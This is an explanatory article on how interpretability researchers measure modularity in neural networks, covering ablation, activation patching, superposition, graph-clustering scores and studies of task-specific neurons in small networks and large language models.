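# Measuring how modular the circuits inside neural networks are

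## What it means for parts of a network to have separate functions

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units and the weighted connections between them. Training sets the weights, and nobody assigns a function to any particular unit. Modularity is the degree to which separate parts of the trained network carry out separate functions. For example, a language model would be more modular if arithmetic depended on one set of parts and the recall of facts on another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, mostly measure modularity by switching off or altering one part and checking which abilities suffer and which survive. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict arises because they differ on what counts as a part.

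### The parts of a transformer

The neuron is the smallest part in common use. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function, such as a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations of a layer form a vector in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of neuron 7 to one part of neuron 12.

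Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each token position then carries a running vector, called the residual stream, through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer by what it takes from this stream and what it adds. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each token so far, collects information from those positions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It maps the vector to a layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a non-linear function and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model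 converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Heads and MLP blocks only add to the stream, so its content at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have contributed. A head in layer 2 can therefore supply input directly to a head in layer 20. This lets researchers draw a transformer as a graph. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) does this in the usual way, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one node can contribute to the input of another. Almost every node then has an edge to almost every later one. A circuit is a sparse subgraph of this dense graph, a small set of parts and their connections, that researchers hold causally responsible for a behaviour. One of the first circuits they traced nearly in full is in the language model GPT-2 Small. It consists of attention heads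 that complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom sat down to eat, Tom passed the salt to" with the name that occurs only once.

A part is any piece of a network that a researcher can alter on its own, including a single neuron or a direction. A component is a larger part, either a whole attention head or a whole MLP block. The models in Li and Subramani's main comparison, all small by current standards, have 234 to 1,188 components but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

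### Wiring, function and design

Two properties go by the name of modularity. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections run within groups of units and not between them. The standard measure, Q, compares the connections inside the groups with what a randomly wired graph would have. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, worked with a case simple enough to write down: two groups of neurons, fully connected inside, with a fraction p of all possible connections running between them. Then

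Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p),

which is 0 when the groups are completely interconnected and reaches its maximum of one half when nothing joins them.

Functional modularity is the degree to which distinct functions depend on distinct parts of a network. It concerns what the parts do, so counting connections cannot measure it. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a closely related idea, functional specialization, as the extent to which a sub-network can do a sub-task independently. Béna and Goodman built some networks with high structural modularity but little functional modularity.

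In modular software, a programmer decides in advance what each module is for and defines the interface through which other modules may use it, so the inside can be rewritten without changing the rest. A transformer resembles modular software in that engineers assemble it from repeated blocks of a few standard types, but the design of an MLP block specifies only how it computes, not what it computes. Béna and Goodman caution that networks built from standard blocks need not be functionally modular in the way many people think the brain is.

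Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, looked for properties that physical, biological and social systems might share, and one of them was near-decomposability. According to the essay *Complex systems* (2011), a system is decomposable if its behaviour is just the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts, and nearly decomposable if the parts affect one another only slightly. Near-decomposability therefore comes in degrees, as does modularity in networks. Simon's example, retold in Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, is heat in an insulated building divided into rooms and cubicles. Heat passes easily between cubicles in the same room and slowly between rooms. Over a short time one can study a room as though it stood alone, and over a longer time only the combined effect of the other rooms matters.

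In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a stricter definition of modularity for the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of a Fodorian module, including domain specificity (it handles only certain kinds of input), informational encapsulation (it has little access to information held elsewhere) and characteristic, specific patterns of breakdown. Fodor thought that systems such as early vision were modular but that reasoning was not. Breakdown is the most important feature for measurement, because if two abilities rely on separate modules, it should be possible to lose one and keep the other.

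Since the nineteenth century, neuropsychologists have used the effects of brain damage to infer which functions are separate. Paul Broca's patients could no longer speak but still understood speech. Carl Wernicke's patients spoke fluently, but their speech was jumbled and they did not understand others. Post-mortems found that the two groups had damage in different areas of the brain. Either group alone would show a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one function and spares another. This could happen even if both functions use the same machinery, as long as one needs more of it. Together, the two groups show a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs function 1 and spares function 2, while damage to part B impairs function 2 and spares function 1. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who reviewed what interpretability can borrow from neuroscience, rank a double dissociation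 as stronger evidence of separate functions than a single one, though the inference still has limits.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation, the counterpart of a lesion in an artificial network, removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with another value. The replacement can be zero, an average or a value from another input, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a value that later layers have never received from it, so the damage combines the loss of the neuron's information with the effect of an abnormal input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) raises this problem for networks trained without randomly switching off layers. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average, about 5, which removes the variation and keeps the usual level. But an average can also be abnormal, since a neuron that is always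 either 0 or 10 can have a mean of 5, a value it never takes.

Counterfactual ablation, also called resample ablation, replaces a part's activation with the one it had on a different input, so every inserted value is one that the network really produces. A researcher repeats this over many inputs and averages the effects, whereas mean ablation averages the activations first and measures one effect. *The Hydra Effect* describes resampling as probably the most principled option, and also the most complicated to run.

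Activation patching is a more precise form of ablation in which the replacement activation comes from a carefully chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores its internal activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP block, with the stored value. If the score for "Rome" falls and the score for "Paris" rises, that block carries information about which landmark the prompt concerns. The researcher repeats this for every other block.

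The two prompts have the same language and grammar, and both ask for a place, so patching parts that deal only with those things has no effect. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would find the parts that represent the language of the text. Patching always tests the difference between two inputs, so it can miss a part that both inputs need.

Patching can also go in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, and denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these methods can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't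 restore it because the other is still corrupted. If the output needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores it, but noising only one has no effect because the other is enough, so a redundant part can look useless in a noising experiment.

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each part. That is feasible for several hundred components and very slow for 300,000 neurons over a thousand prompts. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus. Let m be the quantity of interest, for instance the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. Let a be a part's activation on the clean input and a′ its activation on the corrupted input. Then

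estimated effect of patching = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a.

The first factor is the activation difference. The second is the gradient, the rate at which m changes when the activation changes slightly. If a neuron's activation drops from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, m is estimated to fall by 0.6. One backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives the gradients for all parts at once. The estimate can be wrong because the formula assumes that m changes linearly between the two activations, and networks are nonlinear. Li and Subramani mostly used a variant called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points on the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Li and Subramani then kept the highest-scoring parts as the circuit for that prompt.

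*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six decisions researchers must make in any ablation test of a circuit: how finely to divide the network, which type of part to ablate, what value to insert, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

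A part is necessary for a function if the function fails without it. Removing any large set of parts does some harm, so the test needs a control. Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of other parts of the same size and the same mix of types, and counted only the additional loss of accuracy towards necessity. A set of parts is sufficient if it can support the function by itself. The usual check is to ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour persists. A circuit that passes is called faithful.

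A part can be necessary or sufficient for a function without being specific to it. The step that turns tokens into vectors is necessary for addition, for recalling capitals and for everything else a language model does, so its necessity for addition doesn't show that it is specific to addition. Specificity is the degree to which altering a part affects one function and leaves others alone, and testing it takes at least two tasks. Li and Subramani express it as a specificity gap, which is a task's drop in accuracy when its own circuit is ablated minus its average drop when the circuits of other tasks are ablated. A gap near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit hurts its accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit does on average. Of the three properties, specificity bears most directly on functional modularity, but much of the older work on circuits tested only necessity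 and sufficiency.

### Superposition

All these tests require choosing which parts to alter. Neurons are a convenient choice because the architecture already defines them, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call this property polysemanticity, and neuroscientists call it mixed selectivity when it occurs in brains. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation based on features, which are properties of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a mention of a particular person in a text. In its account, networks represent features as directions in activation space. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, and the features then have to share neurons.

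Take three features, A, B and C, and a layer of two neurons. The two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three directions fit if they point 120 degrees apart. Triangles of this kind are among the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found in their small trained networks. Written as activations of neuron 1 and neuron 2, which may be negative in this toy model, the features are

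A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's coordinates, adds the products and turns a negative result into zero. When only A is present, the detector for A gives 1, and those for B and C give −0.5, which becomes 0. Detection is equally perfect when only B or only C is present. When A and B occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both detectors give 0.5 where they should give 1. This error, called interference, arises because the directions are not at right angles. It stays small as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active and two seldom occur together. Large layers have room for far more features than this plane, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

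Ablating neuron 2 by setting it to zero leaves feature A unchanged. Feature B now produces the activations (−0.5, 0), and the detectors for B and C both give 0.25, so the next layer can no longer distinguish B from C. Ablating neuron 1 instead removes A and reduces B and C from 1 to 0.75 each. Neuron 1 has no single function, because it carries all of A and some of B and C. Neuron 2 has no feature to itself and contributes the difference between B and C. A researcher who tested only neurons would find overlapping functions, even though each of the layer's three features has its own direction.

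Testing directions does not fully remove the difficulty. A's direction lies along neuron 1, so deleting it removes the same quarter of B's and C's signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that under superposition one causal edit may affect several features in this way. However, not every neuron has to be shared. Elhage and colleagues also analysed an arrangement in which one feature has a dimension to itself and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. With A on neuron 1 and the other two on neuron 2, neuron 1 would have a clear function. Which arrangement a network learns depends on how sparse the features are and how much each matters to the task.

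### Four views of where functions lie

Researchers hold four views on whether and where a network's functions separate. The structural view defines modules by their wiring, as groups of units that connect densely with one another and sparsely with the rest. The neuron view holds that different functions use largely different neurons, even where the same heads and MLP blocks serve many tasks. A third view is that functions separate by directions or weight components (simple pieces that add up to the network's weights), which cut across neurons. Others hold that functions share most of their parts, and that little in the network is specific to any one function.

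Whether a network's parts have separate functions determines whether researchers can study it piece by piece, as they can with Simon's near-decomposable systems, or must trace each part's interactions with all the others to understand its role. It also determines whether a developer can change one ability without disturbing the rest. Some editing methods rewrite particular weight matrices to alter a single fact, but Li and Subramani point out that the edit may change other behaviour if the same matrices support many tasks.

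## The view that modules are groups of densely connected units

An ablation test can reveal only the functions that a researcher thinks to test. Comparing addition with the recall of capitals, for example, shows whether those two abilities separate, but nothing about any others. Under the structural view, researchers avoid this limit by looking for modules in the connections between units, so they don't have to choose tasks or guess the functions in advance. In its purest form, this approach also needs no data, because researchers can work out the groups from the weights alone.

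A causal argument also supports this view. One neuron can influence another only through connections, so two groups joined by a few weak connections should have little effect on each other, much as the insulated rooms in Herbert Simon's example exchange little heat. If training divided a network this way, researchers could find the groups first and then work out what each one does.

### Scoring a partition

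A partition divides the nodes of a graph into groups that do not overlap. Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman introduced Q in network science as a score for partitions. For a graph with m edges,

Q = sum over groups of [ L/m − (d/2m)² ],

where L is the number of edges inside a group and d is the sum of its nodes' degrees (a node's degree is the number of edges that meet there). L/m is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The squared term is the share to expect by chance. Each edge has two ends, so the graph has 2m ends, of which the group holds d. If the ends paired up at random, both ends of an edge would fall in the group with a probability of about (d/2m)². The formula that Béna and Goodman used for two equal groups is a special case.

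Take six nodes that form two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, with one more edge between nodes 3 and 4. The graph has seven edges. Each triangle contains three of them, and its degrees add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. With each triangle as a group,

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36.

Moving node 3 into the other group lowers Q to 0.12, and putting all six nodes into one group gives 0. When edges have different strengths, Q uses sums of edge weights instead of edge counts.

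The other common score is the normalized cut, or n-cut. For each group, it divides the weight of the edges that leave the group by the sum of the group's degrees, then adds the results. Lower values are better. One edge leaves each triangle, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. Moving node 3 to the wrong group raises it to 2/4 + 2/10 = 0.70. Some definitions halve the sum, which doesn't change how groupings rank.

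The n-cut works only for comparing partitions with the same number of groups. *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a post from a 2022 research training programme, illustrates this with a deck of 52 cards. Each card has an edge to the 12 others of its suit and to the 3 others of its face value. The scores for four ways of dividing the deck are as follows.

| Division | n-cut | n-cut per group | Q |
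|---|---|---|---|
| One pile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two piles of two suits each | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Four suits | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Thirteen face values | 10.4 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The post gives 0.2 for the four suits, but this is the value for one suit, not the sum over all four. The undivided deck has the best n-cut. A reader of the post suggested dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, which gives the proportion of edge ends that lead out of a randomly chosen group. That makes the numbers easier to interpret, but the undivided deck still comes first. The four suits score best on Q, so a researcher who uses Q doesn't need to fix the number of groups in advance.

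The post's remedy is to accept a number of groups only if exactly one partition achieves the lowest n-cut for that number. There are three equally good ways to pair up the suits but only one way to separate all four, so four groups qualify and two do not. This rule fails on weighted graphs because two partitions almost never have exactly equal scores, so nearly every number of groups qualifies.

### Turning weights into a graph

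In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) converted neural networks into graphs using a method that Daniel Filan and colleagues had developed. Each neuron becomes a node. Two neurons in neighbouring layers share an edge if a weight connects them, and the strength of the edge is the absolute value of that weight, so −3 and +3 both become 3. In convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, the whole output of one filter counts as a single neuron, and the strength of the edge between two such neurons is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that link them.

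Hod and colleagues also built graphs from activity, where the strength of the edge between two neurons is the squared rank correlation of their activations over a set of images. Even neurons in distant layers can therefore have an edge between them.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for every large graph. Spectral clustering finds an approximate answer. It begins by giving each node a number, chosen so that strongly connected nodes get similar numbers. Let W be the table of edge weights, D a table with the nodes' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and L = D − W. The numbers for the nodes form a vector u that solves

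Lu = λDu.

The solution with the smallest λ gives every node the same number, which is no help in dividing them. For the two triangles, the next solution assigns nodes 1 to 6 the numbers

1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1.

Nodes in one triangle have positive values and nodes in the other have negative values, with the two nodes that join the triangles closest to zero. The algorithm forms k groups by taking the first k solutions, which give each node k coordinates, and grouping nodes whose coordinates are close together. Hod and colleagues set k to 16 for their smaller networks and 32 for their largest.

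### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Every graph has a best partition, so a low n-cut means little without a comparison. Filan's group compared each trained network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps the same weights but changes which units they connect, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than the copies, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible.

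An early report of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), covers small image classifiers. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks with dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, and ten without it. They then trained each network further while removing 90% of its weights, divided it into four groups, and compared it with 320 shuffled copies of itself. The pruned networks often had a lower n-cut than all 320 copies, which would happen by chance about once in 321 tries. But five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were less clusterable than all of their copies.

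According to Hod and colleagues, the fuller study that Filan's group published in 2021 established that deep networks are often clusterable, though this is relative to random networks. In absolute terms, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic". Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) similarly found highly enmeshed clusters when they applied spectral clustering to pre-trained models in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, so they then trained networks to be clustered. Training therefore seems to make the wiring more modular in many cases, but the resulting groups are still far too interconnected for a researcher to study in isolation.

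### Whether the clusters have functions

A cluster of densely connected neurons may not have a distinct function. Hod and colleagues tested whether clusters are locally specialized, meaning that each performs some comprehensible sub-task. They began from an ideal case in which every sub-task is necessary, only one group of neurons performs it, and that group does nothing else. Removing such a group should harm the network's performance, which they call importance, and its neurons should respond to related things, which they call coherence.

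The researchers tested networks from small classifiers trained on MNIST's handwritten digits to large ones trained on ImageNet's photographs. They split each cluster by layer and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. To measure a group's importance, they set all the weights into and out of it to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy.

They summarised the comparisons with a Fisher statistic and an effect measure. The Fisher statistic shows whether unusually many clusters rank near the top. They converted each cluster's rank among the random groups to a fraction p, which is small for the highest ranks, and averaged −log p over the clusters. A cluster with p = 0.05 contributes 3.0 and one with p = 0.5 contributes 0.7. Clusters no different from random groups would average 0.98. The effect measure describes the typical cluster by averaging 2x/(x + μ),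 where x is a cluster's score and μ is the mean score of its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means the cluster scores about 10% higher.

The Fisher statistic for importance was significantly high in 19 of 20 combinations of network and clustering method, reaching 2.54 in VGG-16, a large ImageNet classifier. But the effect measure was below 1 in 13 of the 20. In those cases the typical cluster mattered less than a random group of the same size, even though a few clusters mattered a great deal. Clustering therefore finds some groups worth studying, but it does not divide the whole network into important parts.

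Hod and colleagues measured coherence in several ways, with conflicting results. In one test, they generated an image that excited a group of neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can excite the whole group, the neurons probably detect related things. Clusters did significantly better than random groups in 15 of 20 combinations. The typical cluster's advantage was mostly small, with effect measures of at most 1.10, except in a mid-sized network clustered by activity, where they were 1.33 and 1.38.

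Hod and colleagues' other main test of coherence was closer to a test of specificity. They checked whether removing a cluster harmed some image classes much more than others, by subtracting the smallest drop in accuracy for any class from the largest. The Fisher statistic was significant in only 2 of 20 combinations, and the effect measure was below 1 in all 20. Removing a typical cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. This counts against the idea that clusters are modules for recognising particular classes. It does not rule out other kinds of specialisation, since a group that detects wheels would help the network recognise both cars and trucks.

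Hod and colleagues trained networks on a simpler task, in which each image showed two digits side by side and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. When they clustered the units in the first layer, almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image. The clustering recovered this obvious structure in the task without being given the two halves as categories.

Clusters may be coherent simply because they contain neurons that are near-copies of one another. Such neurons have similar weights and activations, so a clustering algorithm will tend to group them. Hod and colleagues reply that clusters based on activity should pick up copies more readily than clusters based on weights, yet the activity-based clusters were not reliably more important or more coherent. Redundancy is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could still be part of it.

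### Grouping neurons by what drives them or by what they affect

Q can also score graphs whose edges represent similarity of function instead of physical connections. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, used Q this way to ask what it means for two neurons to have the same function. Upstream measures compare how neurons respond to inputs, and downstream measures compare how they affect outputs. Two neurons might both respond to a closed loop in a handwritten digit, while one raises the score for "8" and the other lowers the score for "1". An upstream measure would treat them as similar, but a downstream measure might not.

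Lange and colleagues used two upstream measures and two downstream measures. The upstream measures were the covariance of two neurons' activations across images and the similarity of their sensitivity to small changes in the pixels. One downstream measure compared how changes in each neuron affect the final layer. The other followed the engineer Hod Lipson's proposal that a part is less modular the more its effect on the system depends on what other parts are doing. It used a second derivative, the rate at which one neuron's effect on the network's error changes as the other neuron's activation changes. They applied each measure with and without rescaling, and found the grouping with the highest Q for each of the eight resulting versions.

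In their first experiment, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST under 30 settings, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. Upstream measures usually agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did downstream measures. There was little agreement between the two families, although the researchers had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results. The same division appeared in wider and deeper networks. Training slightly increased agreement between the families, and much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks.

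This complicates the idea that wiring alone can identify a network's modules. If grouping neurons by what they respond to gives different groups than grouping them by which outputs they affect, there may be no single grouping for the wiring to match. The evidence comes from small networks trained to classify digits, a task that Lange and colleagues note may not have a meaningful modular solution. They think the two kinds of group could plausibly align better in larger models trained on more structured tasks.

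The same experiments show that redundant neurons can produce a high Q. Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons, but in the original networks it raised Q more than either of the other training techniques they tried. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout removed. Such copies are useful to a network, but a group of them is not what engineers mean by a module.

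### What the scores and the graph leave out

Q measures how far a partition exceeds chance, but researchers search for the partition with the highest Q, and that search can find groups where none exist. Twelve nodes in a plain ring have no communities. Cutting the ring into three chains of four nevertheless gives

Q = 3 × [3/12 − (8/24)²] = 0.42,

which is higher than the 0.36 for the two triangles. Random graphs have the same problem, because their edges fall unevenly by chance and the search exploits the unevenness. A shuffled control, like the one Filan's group used, guards against this error by giving random graphs the same opportunity.

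Q can also overlook small groups in large graphs, and controls do not fix this. Suppose several triangles form a ring, with one edge between each triangle and the next. With six triangles, Q is 0.58 when each triangle is its own group and 0.54 when neighbours are merged into pairs, so the correct grouping scores higher. With ten triangles, the values are 0.65 and 0.68, so the pairs score higher. This happens because fewer edges are expected by chance between any two triangles in a larger graph, so even a single edge can exceed the expected number, and merging the two triangles then raises Q. A function that uses a few dozen neurons in a network of 300,000 could be merged into a larger group in the same way.

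Converting a neural network to a weighted graph causes deeper problems, because the graph omits information that affects what the network computes. Taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights. If two neurons always have equal activations and connect to a third with weights of +2 and −2, their effects cancel, yet the graph contains two strong edges. The graph also omits biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum. A ReLU neuron with a large negative bias may never activate, so none of its connections would affect the output. In a transformer, the amount of information that attention heads move between positions depends on the text, so no fixed edge weight describes that connection.

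Even without these complications, the same function can have many different graphs. For an input of 1, a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3 contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the next layer. If we multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the contribution is still 0.3 × 20 = 6. The two versions agree for every input, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10.

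But rescaling changes the graph. With input A, neuron H and output B, the original n-cut is 1.25 if H is grouped with B and 1.43 if H is grouped with A, so H belongs with B. After rescaling, the n-cut is 1.97 if H is grouped with B and 1.01 if H is grouped with A, so H belongs with A. Rescaling therefore moves the neuron to a different module without changing what the network computes.

A defender of the structural view can answer that the scales produced by training are not arbitrary. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, pushes the network towards the version in which the incoming and outgoing weights are equal, here about 2.45 each. Researchers could also rescale every network to a standard form before building the graph. Either step would make the result repeatable, but neither would show that the chosen scale is the one that reveals the modules.

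Many sets of weights can implement the same function, which Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call degeneracy in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Rescaling is one example, and another arises when the activations in a layer depend on one another. Suppose neuron 3's activation always equals the sum of those of neurons 1 and 2. A later neuron then receives the same signal whether it reads neuron 3 with a weight of 1 or reads neurons 1 and 2 with a weight of 1 each. The two versions have different edges, so rescaling single neurons can't make their graphs match.

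### The search for a principled definition

Graphs based on activity avoid the rescaling problem, because multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive constant doesn't change their rank order. But neurons can have correlated activity without communicating. In 2022, researchers who had begun working together at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, proposed measuring modularity by the information that parts of a network send one another.

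Their starting point was mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It ignores the scale of the weights and counts only distinctions that affect the receiver. A neuron that registers only whether its input is positive receives 1 bit if the input is positive half the time, and 0.47 bits if it is positive nine times out of ten.

Mutual information also has a flaw, which the group illustrated with a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts tend to rise together. If separate parts of the network compute them, those parts share a great deal of information even if they never exchange a signal. Subtracting whatever both parts could have obtained from the input does not solve this, because everything inside a network follows from its input and the subtraction would remove real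 communication too. For example, if one part divides a number by three and another part uses the result, the second has received something useful, even though it could in principle have done the division itself.

The group's solution was to intervene. Instead of observing part B, the researcher sets B to values unrelated to the current input and observes how part C responds. The information that B sends to C is then

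sum over b and c of P(b) × P(c | do(B = b)) × log₂ [P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)],

where "do" marks a value that the researcher has imposed. Suppose that the input is a coin toss and that B and C each copy it independently. Their mutual information is 1 bit. But forcing B to heads or tails does not change C, so the new measure gives 0. If C copies B instead, forcing B does change C, and the measure gives 1 bit. To find modules, one would look for the split of the network across which the least information passes, and compare that amount with the average over all splits.

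This step brings the structural view much closer to activation patching and shares its difficulty of deciding which values to insert. The group was most uncertain about this step. They had not tested the measure on a network when they proposed it, and they expected the full procedure to require far too much computation for a real network. Estimating probabilities over the joint activity of many neurons is also hard. They soon began to question using neurons as the basic unit, since so many neurons are polysemantic, and considered defining modules as subspaces, which are sets of directions in activation space that need not line up with neurons.

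Bushnaq and colleagues later approached the problem through degeneracy, asking how many of a network's parameters affect its behaviour. In the rescaling example, two weights affect the output only through their product, so they effectively count as one parameter. In the simplest case, the effective number of parameters is the total minus the number of independent ways to change them without changing the function. For real networks, they count changes that leave the outputs almost the same, but how large a difference to ignore is an open problem.

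They then argue heuristically that modular networks are likely to be more degenerate than others, and use this argument to develop a metric for identifying modules. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how such models learn, implies that training is biased towards degenerate solutions. If the heuristic argument is right, there would be a reason to expect some modularity in trained networks, and a way to look for it that does not depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights a network has.

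## The view that separate functions use separate neurons

Researchers who hold the neuron view start from functions rather than wiring. They choose a set of tasks, find the neurons each task depends on, and measure how much those sets overlap. Ordinary training does not reward a network for using separate neurons for separate tasks, so if the sets are largely distinct, learning the tasks must have been enough to separate them.

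### Task-specific clusters in small networks

Some early evidence came from neuroscientists who wanted to know why the brain has separate areas, according to the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019). Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks at once in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019). A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at every time step, so it can remember a stimulus that has disappeared. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to choose the stronger of two stimuli.

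Yang and colleagues measured a neuron's part in each task by the variance of its activation. Let TV(A) be the variance of one neuron's activation across the trials of task A, which differ in their stimuli. A high value means that the neuron's activity depends on the stimulus. Fractional task variance compares two tasks:

FTV(A, B) = [TV(A) − TV(B)] / [TV(A) + TV(B)].

A neuron's fractional task variance (FTV) is +1 if it varies only during task A, −1 if it varies only during task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. Variances of 0.8 and 0.2 give an FTV of 0.6. Researchers plot the values for all the neurons in a network. As *Decoding the Enigma* (2023) explains, a single peak around zero means that most neurons have no preference between the two tasks. Peaks near the two ends mean that the tasks use different neurons.

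Researchers can also list each neuron's variance in every task and group neurons with similar lists. Yang and colleagues found that the neurons in their networks formed clusters, each active mainly in particular tasks, but only under certain conditions. One is the choice of activation function. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 11 tasks, in which some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1. Both kinds got more than 95% of trials right on every task. For the opposite-direction task and the stronger-stimulus task, 74% of neurons in the softplus networks had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Networks can therefore do the same tasks well whether or not most of their neurons are specialised, although re-analysis by subspace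 finds more separation than these figures suggest.

FTV measures how much a neuron's activation varies during a task, and activation can vary a great deal without influencing the answer. FTV also misses a neuron that stays at one level throughout task A and at another throughout task B, because it has no variance in either task even though it distinguishes the two. Ablation is the natural way to check whether neurons affect the answer. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, for example, used FTV to compare tasks, then silenced whole clusters of neurons and measured how many trials the network still completed and how many it got right.

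Dobs and colleagues (2022) reported a similar division in vision. They trained convolutional networks to recognise both faces and objects, and the networks developed a distinct subnetwork for each. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) cite both results as precedents in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. Language models are a harder case because they learn from text that mixes many abilities and isn't divided into tasks.

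### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks in four domains and matched each domain to a network of regions in the human brain. Eight language tasks test grammar, word forms and word meanings. Twenty formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and short computer programs, which in people engage the multiple demand network, a group of regions active in many kinds of difficult task. Nine physical reasoning tasks involve judging, for example, whether an object will float or sink. Nine social reasoning tasks involve judging what someone feels, believes or wants, or whether an action is acceptable.

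Each task consists of minimal pairs, inputs that differ in a single way that changes the right answer. An addition task pairs "86 + 15 =" with "86 + 16 =". An emotion task asks how Ali feels after winning a competition and after losing it. The researchers kept only pairs for which a model answered both versions correctly, and only tasks on which it did so for at least 60% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

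Han and colleagues studied six open-weight models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, from four model families. They used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer. For example, a neuron scores highly for subject-verb agreement only if it responds differently to "key" and "keys" and the model's choice between "is" and "are" depends on that response. For each task, they selected the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

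The Jaccard overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons their sets share divided by the number that belong to either set. It averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. In the smallest model, with 1,311 neurons per task, these averages would correspond to about 300 and 76 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size would share only one or two. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than chance would produce, and even tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their neurons.

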